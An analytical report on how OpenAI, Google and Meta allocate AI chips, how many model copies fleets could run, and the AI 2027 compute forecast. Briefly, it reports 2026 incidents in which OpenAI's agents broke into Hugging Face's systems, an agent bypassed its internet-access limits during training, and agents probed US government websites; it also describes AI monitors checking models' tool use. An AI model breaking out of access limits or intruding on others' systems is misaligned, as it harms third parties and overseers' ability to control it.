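GPT-5 is no longer OpenAI's best model, and the fleet could run more or fewer workers with its successors. A model with twice as many active parameters needs about twice as much arithmetic for each token, so the same chips would generate about half as many tokens. A model that solves a task in fewer tokens needs less capacity per worker, so the fleet could run more workers.

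There is some evidence that newer models need fewer tokens. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) compares Astra, which the company was preparing to release that September, with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of exploiting 20 recently disclosed software flaws, Astra succeeded much more often and wrote far fewer tokens. But this was OpenAI's own test in a single field, and a larger model would also need more computing power to produce each token.

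According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Some of this decline comes from cheaper chips, which does not change how much one H100e can do. But if a ninefold improvement, the low end of that range, came entirely from better models and software, the chips that supported 7 million workers at GPT-5's level could support 63 million a year later. Developers may instead use the freed computing power for larger models or longer reasoning, in which case the number of workers would grow less but they could do a wider range of tasks.

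OpenAI also began to use more of its capacity to monitor its own models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that other AI systems now check what the company's advanced models do with software tools, both in much of its training and whenever Astra uses tools. This monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much capacity as the work it covers, although the figure varies widely. If all the work on a fixed fleet needed such monitoring, the fleet could run about a sixth fewer copies.

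OpenAI's fleet is likely to grow faster than any of these overheads. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI will have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, up from 1.9 a year earlier. With more efficient chips, that would give it about four times the computing capacity, or 7 million H100e. If each H100e produced 460 tokens a second, the fleet could support about 100 million workers. OpenAI's share of the world's chips would rise much less, from about 11 per cent to 15 per cent, because the world's fleet would also roughly triple that year.

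### How OpenAI divided its capacity

OpenAI already uses its chips for other work, and the share serving customers has changed quickly. In 2024, most of the capacity went to research and development. According to Epoch AI, documents that OpenAI shared with investors listed spending that year of $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on inference. They also listed $1 billion for research, spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed this meant two years, so it counted $2 billion for 2024. That brings research and development to $5 billion, or 74 per cent of the total.

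The documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter of that year were projections. But they fit what else is known about OpenAI's finances. The company took in around $3.7 billion that year and lost a lot of money, as one would expect if it spent $6 to $7 billion on computing.

By 2025, OpenAI was dividing its computing roughly evenly between inference and other uses. The October estimate of 44 per cent for inference is at the lower end. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, calculated that OpenAI spent about $8.8 billion on inference that year, which would be 54 per cent of the $16.3 billion it reportedly spent on cloud computing.

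OpenAI made this change by giving more of its new chips to inference, so it did not have to take chips away from its researchers. If the yearly proportions also held at the end of each year, inference capacity grew from about 100,000 to 870,000 H100e during 2025, while research and development capacity tripled from about 290,000 to 870,000. A company whose fleet quadruples in a year can change its priorities substantially without stopping existing work, which is much easier than redirecting chips already in use.

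Even the largest training run used only part of OpenAI's research capacity. Epoch AI estimated that the final training of GPT-4.5 in 2024 used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. That was between a tenth and a quarter of the fleet OpenAI had at the end of that year. Most research capacity goes to experiments, so to free it, OpenAI would have to stop many projects, each with a team that wants its results.

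Epoch AI notes that final training runs keep the hardware busy more consistently than other research does, so those experiments may perform less arithmetic than one would estimate by counting chips. Running copies on research chips might therefore displace less computation than that estimate.

### What redirection would cost

The most visible cost of taking chips from customers is lost revenue. OpenAI's revenue was about $13.1 billion in 2025, an average of $36 million a day. It took in $6.1 billion, or $48 million a day, in the 127 days from the release of GPT-5 on 7 August to that of GPT-5.2 on 11 December, according to Sevilla and colleagues. By the end of the year, daily revenue had reached about $55 million. OpenAI would save little by cutting off its customers, because it rents most of its chips on long contracts and would have to keep paying for them.

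Losing $48 million a day in revenue would come to about $7 for each of 7 million AI workers. With 400,000 workers, the bottom of the interval, it would be $120 each. Epoch AI puts a software engineer's pay at $50 to $100 an hour, or $400 to $800 for a full day. If OpenAI had enough valuable tasks that its models could complete, it could afford to give up its entire revenue for a while. The obstacle would be finding enough of these tasks to fill millions of workdays every day.

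But the loss would continue after service returned, because some customers would have moved to Anthropic or Google. Sevilla and colleagues point out that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months of its release, so customers had good alternatives. A company that hopes to raise money from investors also needs its revenue to keep growing.

Free users would cost OpenAI less to displace. They accounted for 40 to 50 per cent of its inference spending in 2025. The same share of its inference capacity at the end of the year was about 350,000 to 435,000 H100e, or 2 to 3 per cent of the 16 million H100e operating worldwide. OpenAI could have used that capacity to run 5 or 6 million AI workers without turning away any paying customers.

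OpenAI would still have given something up, because free access is its main form of advertising. In early 2026 the company also began showing ads to some users. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that these ads could bring in $2 billion to $15 billion a year even if the number of users stopped growing. That is $5 million to $41 million a day, and the upper figure is more than OpenAI's average daily revenue in 2025.

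Taking chips from research would cost no revenue at first, but it would delay the next model. OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5 appeared, but earned only about $2 billion in gross profit in the four months GPT-5 was its leading model. Each model has so little time to earn money that a company that stops research for long soon has an outdated product. Redirecting research chips for a week or two would hurt the company much less than redirecting them for half a year.

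OpenAI could not redirect the chips Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has also received no share of the revenue from those chips since the two companies changed their agreement in April 2026.

OpenAI's management decides who gets the company's chips, and it may not keep even a public promise about them. In 2023, OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing capacity it then had to a new team called Superalignment, which was to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people. The whole fleet was about 103,000 H100e at the end of that year, so the promised share was at most around 20,000. The team never received it, according to Fortune (2024), which spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs, and the company disbanded it less than a year after the promise.

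### How quickly OpenAI stopped work in 2026

OpenAI twice stopped much of its most advanced research in the summer and autumn of 2026. The pauses are the best available evidence of how fast its management can move chips from one use to another.

In July, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.) When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, the two weeks were over, but its largest planned run was still on hold.

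OpenAI took much longer to restart work than to stop it. It restored a restricted form of code execution fairly quickly, but then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume. Much of the work on Astra had to wait until engineers had moved it to more secure systems. The largest run restarted on 28 August, and on 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments.

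These delays came mainly from the new security requirements. A company that only wanted more copies of a model it already ran for customers could skip most of them. An ordinary change of priorities could therefore take much less time than the weeks OpenAI needed in August.

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, for TIME, that OpenAI had shifted resources towards safety. According to The Deep View, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Heath that a significant amount of computing capacity and many researchers had gone to alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend) and monitoring. OpenAI also moved alignment and safety projects to its new secure systems first. The Superalignment team had earlier asked for chips for similar work and mostly failed to get them, but in 2026 management wanted the work done.

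OpenAI didn't take this capacity from its customers. Work on its products and other research continued during the pause, according to Fortune (2026). Outside experts cited by Fortune estimated that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the break-in cost $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, or $137 million a day, so even the high estimate equals less than three hours of spending.

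The September pause covered more kinds of work. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around the limits on its internet access. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, staff had 30 minutes to show that such an alert was false, and were otherwise expected to pause the activity.

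OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any inference in which they used tools. It announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Reinforcement learning and internal use of the models resumed on 1 October, after 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

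This pause cost OpenAI at most roughly $750 million, assuming half of its 2026 spending on computing went to research and development, as in 2025. That is the cost of leaving every research chip idle for 11 days, at about $68 million a day. The real figure was surely much lower, because the pause applied only to the most capable models and OpenAI could use the chips for other things. Even the upper limit is only 1.5 per cent of the year's computing budget, so OpenAI can afford to interrupt its research for a week or two.

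Both pauses mainly affected research, where OpenAI could stop work without breaking promises to customers. Taking the other half of its fleet would mean cutting off paying users, and in 2026 OpenAI kept serving them even while it held back its largest training run.

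## The AI 2027 forecast for one leading company

OpenAI's record shows how a developer divided its chips while its models could do only part of the work of AI research, but there are only forecasts for a company whose models could do nearly all of it. The most detailed forecast accompanies *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research during 2027 and has superintelligent AI by the end of the year. Kokotajlo and his colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for such AI, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

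Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, worked out how many chips the world and OpenBrain would have, and how OpenBrain would use them.

### One per cent of the world's chips

Dean forecast that the world would have 100 million H100e by the end of 2027, ten times as many as in March 2025. The leading company would use 15 to 20 per cent of this capacity, and 6 per cent of the company's chips would run AI researchers. These AI researchers, which do most of the research in the scenario, would therefore use only 0.9 to 1.2 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, or roughly 1 million H100e.

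The total of 100 million comes from a supply-chain analysis. Dean expected the area of AI chips produced to grow 1.65-fold a year, limited by packaging and high-bandwidth memory, the bottlenecks of 2023. Their makers could roughly double capacity each year, but each new generation would be harder to make. Dean also expected the work chips do per unit of area to grow about 1.35-fold a year. Together these rates give growth of about 2.25-fold a year.

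The leading company's share would grow because it could pay for more chips. Dean used OpenAI as the example and projected that its revenue would rise from $4 billion in 2024 to $140 billion in 2027, enough to cover about $100 billion of computing costs that year. It would still rent most of its chips but also spend about $90 billion on chips of its own, which would make up 6 per cent of world capacity. By the end of 2027, OpenAI would use 20 per cent of the world's capacity, up from 5 per cent three years earlier. Google's AI developers would have 16 per cent, xAI 12 and Anthropic 11. The combined share of smaller American users would fall the most, from 23 to 11 per cent.

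Dean calls the forecasts of world capacity and of each company's share "uncertain but informed". He describes the division of chips inside the company, including the 6 per cent, as a best guess. This division depends much more than the other forecasts on the scenario's rapid progress in AI.

### How OpenBrain would divide its chips

The table compares Dean's estimates for OpenAI in 2024 with his forecast for the leading company in the last quarter of 2027. Each capacity is one of his percentages multiplied by the company's average fleet, which is 250,000 H100e for OpenAI and 15 million H100e for the leading company.

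| Use | Share, 2024 | Capacity, 2024 (H100e) | Share, late 2027 | Capacity, late 2027 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 100,000 | 20% | 3.0 million |
| Generating synthetic data | 20% | 50,000 | 22% | 3.3 million |
| Research experiments | 4% | 10,000 | 35% | 5.3 million |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 2,500 | 6% | 0.9 million |
| Serving customers | 33% | 83,000 | 13% | 2.0 million |
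| Monitoring | 2% | 5,000 | 4% | 0.6 million |

Synthetic data is text that a developer's models write for use in training. Generating it takes a lot of computing capacity because much of the text is not good enough to keep. Dean guesses that OpenAI kept about one in 16 of the tokens that GPT-4o, one of its 2024 models, generated for this purpose.

Customers would get a much smaller share in 2027 because the company would delay releasing its best models while using them for its own research. The company would still use 24 times as many chips to serve customers as in 2024. It would use more than 500 times as many for experiments, which would take almost six times as much capacity as running the AI researchers.

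Dean's rule for estimating the share used for monitoring is to add the shares for customers and AI researchers and divide by 20. For late 2027 that gives about 1 per cent, but the forecast lists 4 per cent. The higher figure may be more realistic. At the 20 per cent overhead that OpenAI reported in 2026, monitoring both customers' use and the AI researchers would take 3.8 per cent of the fleet.

### How many copies, and how fast

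In the first quarter of 2027, the company would run 300,000 AI researchers on 400,000 H100e, each writing 230 tokens a second. By the last quarter, it would run 600,000 on 1 million H100e, each writing 430 tokens a second. The model would shrink from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion over the year because the company would find ways to get the same ability from a smaller model.

Dean's summary gives a higher estimate of about 1 million copies, each running at 500 words a second, or 50 times the speed of human thought. Together they would produce about two and a half times as much text as the quarterly figures imply. Dean does not explain the difference, but it may be partly because the summary describes the end of 2027, while the quarterly figures are averages.

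A developer can use the same chips to run many slow copies or fewer fast ones, and memory speed limits how fast they run. In early 2027, writing one token for every copy would require reading 5 terabytes of parameters, plus about 25 gigabytes for each copy with 20,000 tokens of text. Dean assumes a future inference chip, designed by the company itself, that reads 720 terabytes a second. If one such chip serves 440 copies, the most its memory can hold, it reads 16 terabytes for each round of tokens, and each copy writes 45 tokens a second. If ten chips together serve only ten copies, each copy writes 1,350 tokens a second, but the output per chip falls by 93 per cent. Dean's figures for early 2027 lie between these extremes. By the same arithmetic, four chips serving 300 copies would give each copy 230 tokens a second, with only about an eighth less output per chip than the slowest arrangement.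 The real loss of output would be larger if the chips had to wait for data from one another, which Dean's calculation does not fully account for.

At the rates for late 2027, the AI researchers would write about 22 trillion tokens a day, not much more than the 19 trillion that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI's models in 2025. The transformation of research in the scenario therefore depends on the models' abilities and how fast each one runs, and requires hardly any increase in the amount of text they write. If the company's whole fleet ran AI researchers at the same speed, it could run 9 or 10 million. The real number would be lower because many of the fleet's chips would be ordinary GPUs, which are less suited to this work than the inference chips.

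### Experiments compete for the same chips

Dean limited the AI researchers to 6 per cent of the company's computing capacity because running more of them would leave too few chips for experiments to test most of their ideas.

*How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, an early 2025 article in Inference Magazine, takes this argument further. Research chips cost AI developers billions of dollars, while even a highly paid researcher costs a few million a year. A company with idle research chips would therefore hire more people until it had enough ideas to keep the chips busy. After that, a new researcher can run an experiment only if someone else gives one up. AI systems that do research also need chips to run. If their ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers, the company should run none of them and use the chips for the humans' experiments.

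Running copies of the AI researchers leaves fewer chips for experiments, which slows research down. Inference Magazine cites Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who guessed that the company's Gemini programme might go five times faster with ten times the computing power. In Dean's forecast for late 2027, the AI researchers get 6 per cent of the computing power and experiments get 35 per cent. If Douglas's relation also holds for smaller changes and for experiments alone, moving that 6 per cent to experiments would speed up research by about 12 per cent. The copies would have to contribute more than that to justify their chips, which seems easy for AI systems that are supposed to be better than any human researcher.

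At a company that uses a smaller share of its chips for experiments, AI researchers would have to improve each experiment much more to make up for the chips they use. Inference Magazine guesses that a typical developer uses 60 per cent of its chips for customers, 20 per cent for its largest training run and only 10 per cent for experiments. Giving AI researchers 6 of those 10 percentage points would slow research by almost half, so they would have to nearly double the value of each remaining experiment just to make up the loss. Such a company would do better to give them chips that had been serving customers, as OpenBrain does in the scenario, though it would then lose revenue.

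Good AI researchers could make up the loss by choosing experiments better. A researcher who can predict that an experiment will fail doesn't need to run it, and the company can use the chips for a more promising one. Inference Magazine acknowledges that research could go much faster this way without more chips. More efficient inference would also help. If the same number of copies needed half as many chips, the company could use the freed chips for experiments or double the number of copies.

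Dean's forecast depends on very large gains of this kind. In 2027, the supply of chips for experiments grows about fivefold, from 1 million to 5.3 million H100e, while the factor by which AI speeds up research rises from 4 to 2,000. Nearly all of that increase in speed would have to come from better ideas and better-chosen experiments.

So much improvement may not be possible. Methods that work in small experiments can fail or do harm in large training runs, and much of a senior researcher's job is to guess which ones will work at scale. Inference Magazine suggests that the best people may already make these guesses about as well as the evidence allows. It also predicts that developers will be slow to adopt research ideas from AIs, since it is hard to tell whether an AI's idea is slightly better or slightly worse than a good human one, and a company that switched to AI ideas too early would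 fall behind its competitors.

The little evidence from actual use suggests that chips limit the gains. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, reports that the median respondent in a survey of Anthropic's technical staff said AI had doubled their coding speed. The group concludes that research as a whole sped up much less, because faster coding does not provide more chips for experiments. Such a survey is weak evidence even about coding. In a controlled trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025.

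### How the forecast compares with later estimates

For modern chips, Dean's H100-equivalents are almost the same as Epoch AI's. He multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. For 8-bit operations, this gives eight times the speed that Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) compares chips by, so the ratio between two chips stays the same.

Dean forecast that the world would have 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that makers had sold about 20 million. The forecast was this close partly because Dean overestimated the stock at the start of the year and underestimated its growth, and these errors offset each other. Dean expected the stock to grow from 8.5 million by a factor of 2.1. Epoch AI found that it tripled in 2025, which implies that it started the year at less than 7 million.

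Sales since then have exceeded the forecast. Dean expected a total of 40 million by the end of 2026, but makers had already sold an estimated 31 million by the middle of the year. At the growth rate Epoch AI has measured, the total would have passed 40 million around the start of October. If quarterly sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will reach 100 million in the autumn of 2027, slightly earlier than forecast.

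Dean's forecast of the leading company's share has also been accurate so far. Dean forecast that the company would have 9 per cent of the world's chips in the months around the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e, or 8.7 per cent of all the AI chips sold by then. OpenAI's share of chips in operation was higher, but Dean's totals are closer to chips sold. For the year from April 2026, Dean forecast 14 per cent. If OpenAI has 7 million H100e by the end of 2026, as outside forecasts of its power supply suggest, it will have about that share.

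OpenAI's plans for 2027 are also consistent with the forecast. According to Epoch AI, the company expects its data centres to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts that year. Twelve gigawatts would power about 15 million H100e at the efficiency expected for the end of 2026, and perhaps 20 million if chips keep improving at the same rate.

Electricity was the weakest part of the world forecast. Dean expected all AI data centres to need 15 gigawatts in 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about AI in Europe, puts their capacity at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026. Dean assumed 750 watts per H100e, while OpenAI's data centres had about 1,090. A company that has ordered enough chips for a 20 per cent share may therefore need much more power than Dean allowed for.

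### More chips for customers, and a closer race

Dean was less accurate about how OpenAI would use its chips. He expected the share serving customers to fall from 33 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that it rose from about a quarter to about half. This makes his forecast for late 2027 harder to believe. If half of OpenAI's chips still serve customers when it reaches 7 million H100e, customers will be using 3.5 million, well above the 2 million that Dean forecasts for them a year later. To match his forecast, OpenAI would have to take chips away from customers while its total fleet doubled.

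That is possible if AI researchers become valuable enough, as AI 2027 assumes they will. But OpenAI's choices in 2025 were evidence against that outcome.

Dean probably also underestimated the share of OpenAI's capacity used for experiments in 2024. He put it at only 4 per cent, against 40 per cent for training runs, whereas Epoch AI estimates that experiments and other research took more than the final training runs. Some of the difference may come from definitions, since a developer can count a trial training run as either. Still, if experiments already took a large share in 2024, their rise to 35 per cent would be a much smaller change than it appears in the table.

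The forecast also assumes that a leading company's advantage would grow. Dean expected better AI to bring in more revenue for buying chips and to speed up the company's research, so he modelled a single leader. He considered this one of the more uncertain parts of the forecast and wrote that the "leading company" could stand for any of the top three. In the scenario, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its competitors in late 2025. The AI Futures Project later judged that the real lead among American companies was two months at most. With a lead that small, several companies with similar revenues are likely to be bidding for the same chips, so a 20 per cent share for any one of them is less certain than the growth of the world total.

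### Revisions in 2026

The AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the things it could measure had been about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario, though computing capacity was mostly on pace. The group gave the 65 per cent figure less weight than other evidence, because 7 of the 15 graded predictions concerned computing and its main uncertainty is how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing.

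The one possible exception was the size of the largest training run. Dean had forecast a run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations between July 2025 and February 2026, four times as large as the one before it. The group's best guess was that no company had yet trained a model with substantially more computing than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. It was very unsure, because companies keep these figures secret. OpenAI's fleet more than quadrupled during 2025, so if the guess is right, nearly all of the new capacity went to other uses.

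Europe 2031 reports that the AI Futures Project, in forthcoming work, now expects the world's stock of AI chips to grow more slowly in the longer term than it projected in 2025, when it forecast 435 gigawatts by 2030. The main obstacle is the supply of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Europe 2031 estimates that growth is currently 2.2-fold a year and will fall to 1.25-fold by 2031. This would make little difference to the forecast for 2027, because two years of 2.2-fold growth from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 would give 97 million. Dean had also expected chip production to slow after 2027, when AI would begin to strain TSMC's ability to make the chips themselves.

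The dates for automated research have changed more, moving both later and earlier. After its grading exercise, the group calculated that the scenario's final stage, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030 if progress continued at the same relative pace and growth in computing and staff slowed as expected. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it to write code. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the timelines slightly more in August.

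The group also now argues that the scenario should be prevented. Its 2026 report *AI 2040: Plan A* calls on the United States and China to jointly and temporarily pause frontier research, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*.

If chips arrive on schedule and automated research arrives late, the leading company will have more chips for its AI researchers than Dean expected. In the scenario, AI coders surpass the best humans by March 2027. Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone is now about 15 months later. If the world's stock of chips grows 2.2-fold a year, it would be 2.7 times as large by then, and one per cent of it would be 2.7 times as many chips as the scenario's company has for its first AI researchers.

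## How Google and Meta divide their chips

The leading company in *AI 2027* does little besides developing and selling AI, so it can use nearly all of its chips for its own models. Google and Meta each owned more computing capacity at the end of 2025 than OpenAI used. But both also run large advertising businesses, and Google rents chips to other companies, so Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs each had only about half of its parent company's chips in operation.

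### From a quarter of the world's chips to a tenth

Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, a quarter of all the AI chips sold by then. If installation took three months, about 4 million of these were running. Epoch AI later modelled the delay in more detail and estimated that 3.42 million were running, or 21 per cent of the 16 million running worldwide.

About half of Google's machine-learning capacity went to Google Cloud in 2025, according to Anat Ashkenazi, the company's finance chief. She expected just over half to go there in 2026. It is unclear whether she was measuring electricity, money or computing power. Google Cloud rents chips to outside customers, but it also sells businesses access to DeepMind's Gemini models, so Gemini uses some of Cloud's half. The other half supports DeepMind's research, Gemini for consumers, and products such as search, maps and the systems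 that choose advertisements.

Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work takes 35 per cent of the Cloud half and 57 per cent of the internal half. The table applies these percentages to Google's running chips, which total 3.42 million H100e. DeepMind's share comes to 46 per cent, or 1.58 million H100e.

| Use of Google's chips, end of 2025 | Capacity (H100e) | Share of the world's 16 million |
|---|---|---|
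| Google Cloud's outside customers | 1.11 million | 7% |
| Gemini for businesses, sold through Google Cloud | 0.60 million | 4% |
| DeepMind's research and Gemini for consumers | 0.97 million | 6% |
| Recommendation systems and other Google products | 0.74 million | 5% |

The chips in DeepMind's two rows make up a tenth of the world's operating fleet. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for that total is 1.0 to 2.5 million H100e, or 6 to 16 per cent of the fleet.

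Anthropic probably sold more AI to businesses in 2025 than Google did, and it used less than 1 million H100e to run its models for all its customers. Businesses' use of Gemini therefore probably took less than 1 million too. For the internal half, the best clue is "Alphabet-level activities", an item in the accounts of Google's parent company, Alphabet. It came to $16.8 billion in 2025 and was mostly shared AI research, so DeepMind's research budget was probably not far below the $19 billion that OpenAI spent. DeepMind also pays less for computing because it mainly uses Google's own TPUs. If half of the $16.8 billion went on computing, it would have paid for more than 1 million H100e for research alone, though Epoch thinks this may be too high.

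SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated that DeepMind's training used about 40 per cent of Google's total capacity. This is hard to reconcile with Ashkenazi's figure, because if Google Cloud uses half of the capacity, only 10 per cent would remain for consumer Gemini, recommendation systems and everything else.

### How Google's executives allocate chips

In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, said that when he allocates scarce capacity, he starts with what DeepMind needs to develop and train its most advanced models, because the rest of the company depends on them. Google then makes long-range plans for Search, YouTube and Google Cloud. In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), Ashkenazi said that the company first decides how much to invest in total, then divides the money among its businesses and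 watches for changes throughout the year.

The priority Pichai described covers research and training. He didn't say that running Gemini for users also comes before Search or Cloud, so a new model isn't guaranteed the chips it would need to serve many people.

Pichai said in April that Cloud revenue would have been higher if Google had been able to meet demand, though he didn't say by how much or which customers had gone without. Because DeepMind's research comes first in Google's planning, Google may have protected it partly by selling less capacity to new customers, which is much easier than taking chips back from existing ones.

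Existing customers have a growing claim on Google's chips. Google Cloud's backlog, the value of contracts it has signed but not yet fulfilled, rose from $240 billion at the end of 2025 to $462 billion three months later. Alphabet expected to turn just over half of this into revenue within two years. That averages at least $115 billion a year, compared with Google Cloud's revenue at the time of $80 billion a year. The backlog also includes ordinary cloud services that need no AI chips, but Alphabet attributed the increase to demand for AI and to sales of TPUs.

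Cloud revenue then grew even faster, rising 82 per cent year on year in the second quarter of 2026 (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*) and 103 per cent in the third (IBTimes UK, *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*). Google's advertising revenue grew by only 11 per cent in the third quarter.

Some of the new Cloud revenue comes from TPUs that Google sells outright, for customers to install in their own data centres. Google expected most of the revenue from these sales to arrive in 2027. When a customer's rental ends, Google can give the chips to DeepMind, but it cannot do that with chips it has sold.

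Google also rents chips to its AI competitors, including Anthropic and Meta. Meta's contract is worth $10 billion over six years. At about $1.34 an hour per H100e, a typical long-term price in 2025, that would rent roughly 140,000 H100e for the full six years.

Google has also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX, the parent company of its competitor SpaceXAI, for $920 million a month from October 2026. Epoch AI presumes that these are Blackwell chips with a combined capacity of about 280,000 H100e, in which case Google would be paying around $4.50 an hour for each H100e. Its own TPUs probably cost it less than $1 an hour for the same capacity. Google may want these GPUs for cloud customers who prefer Nvidia's chips. Still, it would have little reason to pay so much if it could easily free 280,000 H100e of its own.

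### Why Meta's recommendation systems need so many chips

Recommendation systems have to make new predictions whenever someone opens an app or keeps scrolling, and Meta's systems make trillions of recommendations a day. Meta trains its newer recommendation models, including one called GEM, on thousands of GPUs.

These systems earn money immediately. Meta said better recommendations caused much of both a 5 per cent annual increase in time spent on Facebook and a 30 per cent increase in time spent on Instagram videos. When people spend more time in the apps, they see more advertisements, and advertising brings Meta over $200 billion a year. Epoch AI thinks that improving the recommenders over several years could easily have added tens of billions of dollars to annual revenue. Meta's AI laboratory has no comparable income to offset the cost of its chips.

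Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its "core business", which includes recommendation systems, and not to generative AI. This doesn't establish that recommendation systems received most of the AI spending, because the core business also needs buildings and equipment unrelated to AI. If, for example, 51 per cent of all spending went to the core business and 70 per cent was on AI, recommendation systems could have received as little as 21 per cent of the total, or 30 per cent of the AI spending.

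Industry analysts on a podcast in mid-2025 guessed in passing that recommenders used 50 to 60 per cent of Meta's GPUs. SemiAnalysis separately estimated that about half of the capacity Meta added in 2025 went to its AI laboratory. Both estimates fit a roughly even split between recommenders and the laboratory, but neither source had figures from Meta.

### Meta's shift towards its laboratory

Later in 2025, Meta began to spend much more on its most advanced models. It hired researchers from its competitors at very high salaries and spent about $15 billion on a deal that brought in the chief executive of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised the new laboratory "by far the greatest compute per researcher". A small research group can have a lot of computing power per person while using only a modest part of the fleet, so the number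 of chips the laboratory received can't be inferred from this promise.

Epoch AI's central estimate is that the laboratory had 52 per cent of Meta's running chips at the end of 2025. Meta owned 2.31 million H100e, of which about 1.72 million were running. The laboratory had around 890,000 of these, and nearly 1 million including chips rented from other companies. The remaining 830,000 or so of Meta's running H100e were for recommendation systems. The laboratory's share of Meta's chips could plausibly have been between a third and four-fifths, and Epoch thinks it may have risen further since.

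Zuckerberg also said on an investor call that if the most ambitious AI arrived later than he hoped, Meta would use the extra capacity for its core business, which could "profitably use much more compute" than it had been getting (Meta, 2025). Recommenders are therefore the main competing use for the laboratory's chips, but they are also part of the reason Meta can afford to buy so many, since the chips will still earn money if the laboratory's models disappoint.

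By October 2026, the laboratory's own products also needed more capacity. Meta (2026) announced that it had launched Muse and its first frontier model, Muse Wonder, during the third quarter. Susan Li, the finance chief, told investors that Muse needed so much computing that attracting more users would require "significant investment", according to Freedom Bunker's *META Erases Most Afterhours Gains* (2026). She also expected the cost efficiency of its computing to improve more than tenfold within a year. Until then, unless Meta can get more chips, it will have to choose among serving Muse's users, training Muse's successor and improving its advertising.

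### Meta's rentals

Meta has tried to get more chips by renting them. In 2025 it signed contracts with two neoclouds, CoreWeave ($14.2 billion) and Nebius ($3 billion), and with Google ($10 billion). It also reportedly agreed to a $20 billion deal with Oracle. Together the four deals would cost $7 billion to $8 billion a year if the Oracle contract lasts six years. At 2025 prices, that would pay for 600,000 to 680,000 H100e, around two-thirds of what Meta's laboratory had at the end of 2025.

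Little of this capacity was running yet. CoreWeave expected its part to start in 2026, and its accounts suggest that in the first quarter Meta was paying at most a third of the eventual rate. Epoch AI estimates that Meta was renting about 91,000 H100e from all its suppliers at the end of 2025, but gives a one in four chance that it was renting none.

These contracts restrict Meta differently from how Google's customer contracts restrict Google. Meta can give rented chips to any team, but it has to keep paying for them. At the end of 2025, its non-cancellable commitments, which include expenses other than computing, were $30 billion for 2026, falling to about $20 billion a year by 2029 and 2030.

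### What the companies could interrupt within days

Google and Meta publicly discuss their plans for coming quarters and years, so we have to infer what they could stop within days from how they use their chips. Research is the easiest use to interrupt, because a training run can save its progress and continue later. Nothing obvious would prevent either company from stopping research as quickly as OpenAI did in July 2026.

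They could also stop training new recommendation models while the existing ones kept choosing posts and advertisements. Recommendations would gradually become less accurate as people's interests and the available content changed, but revenue would probably not collapse in the first few days. Google could switch off some free AI features, such as the summaries Gemini writes for Search, although some users might turn to a competitor.

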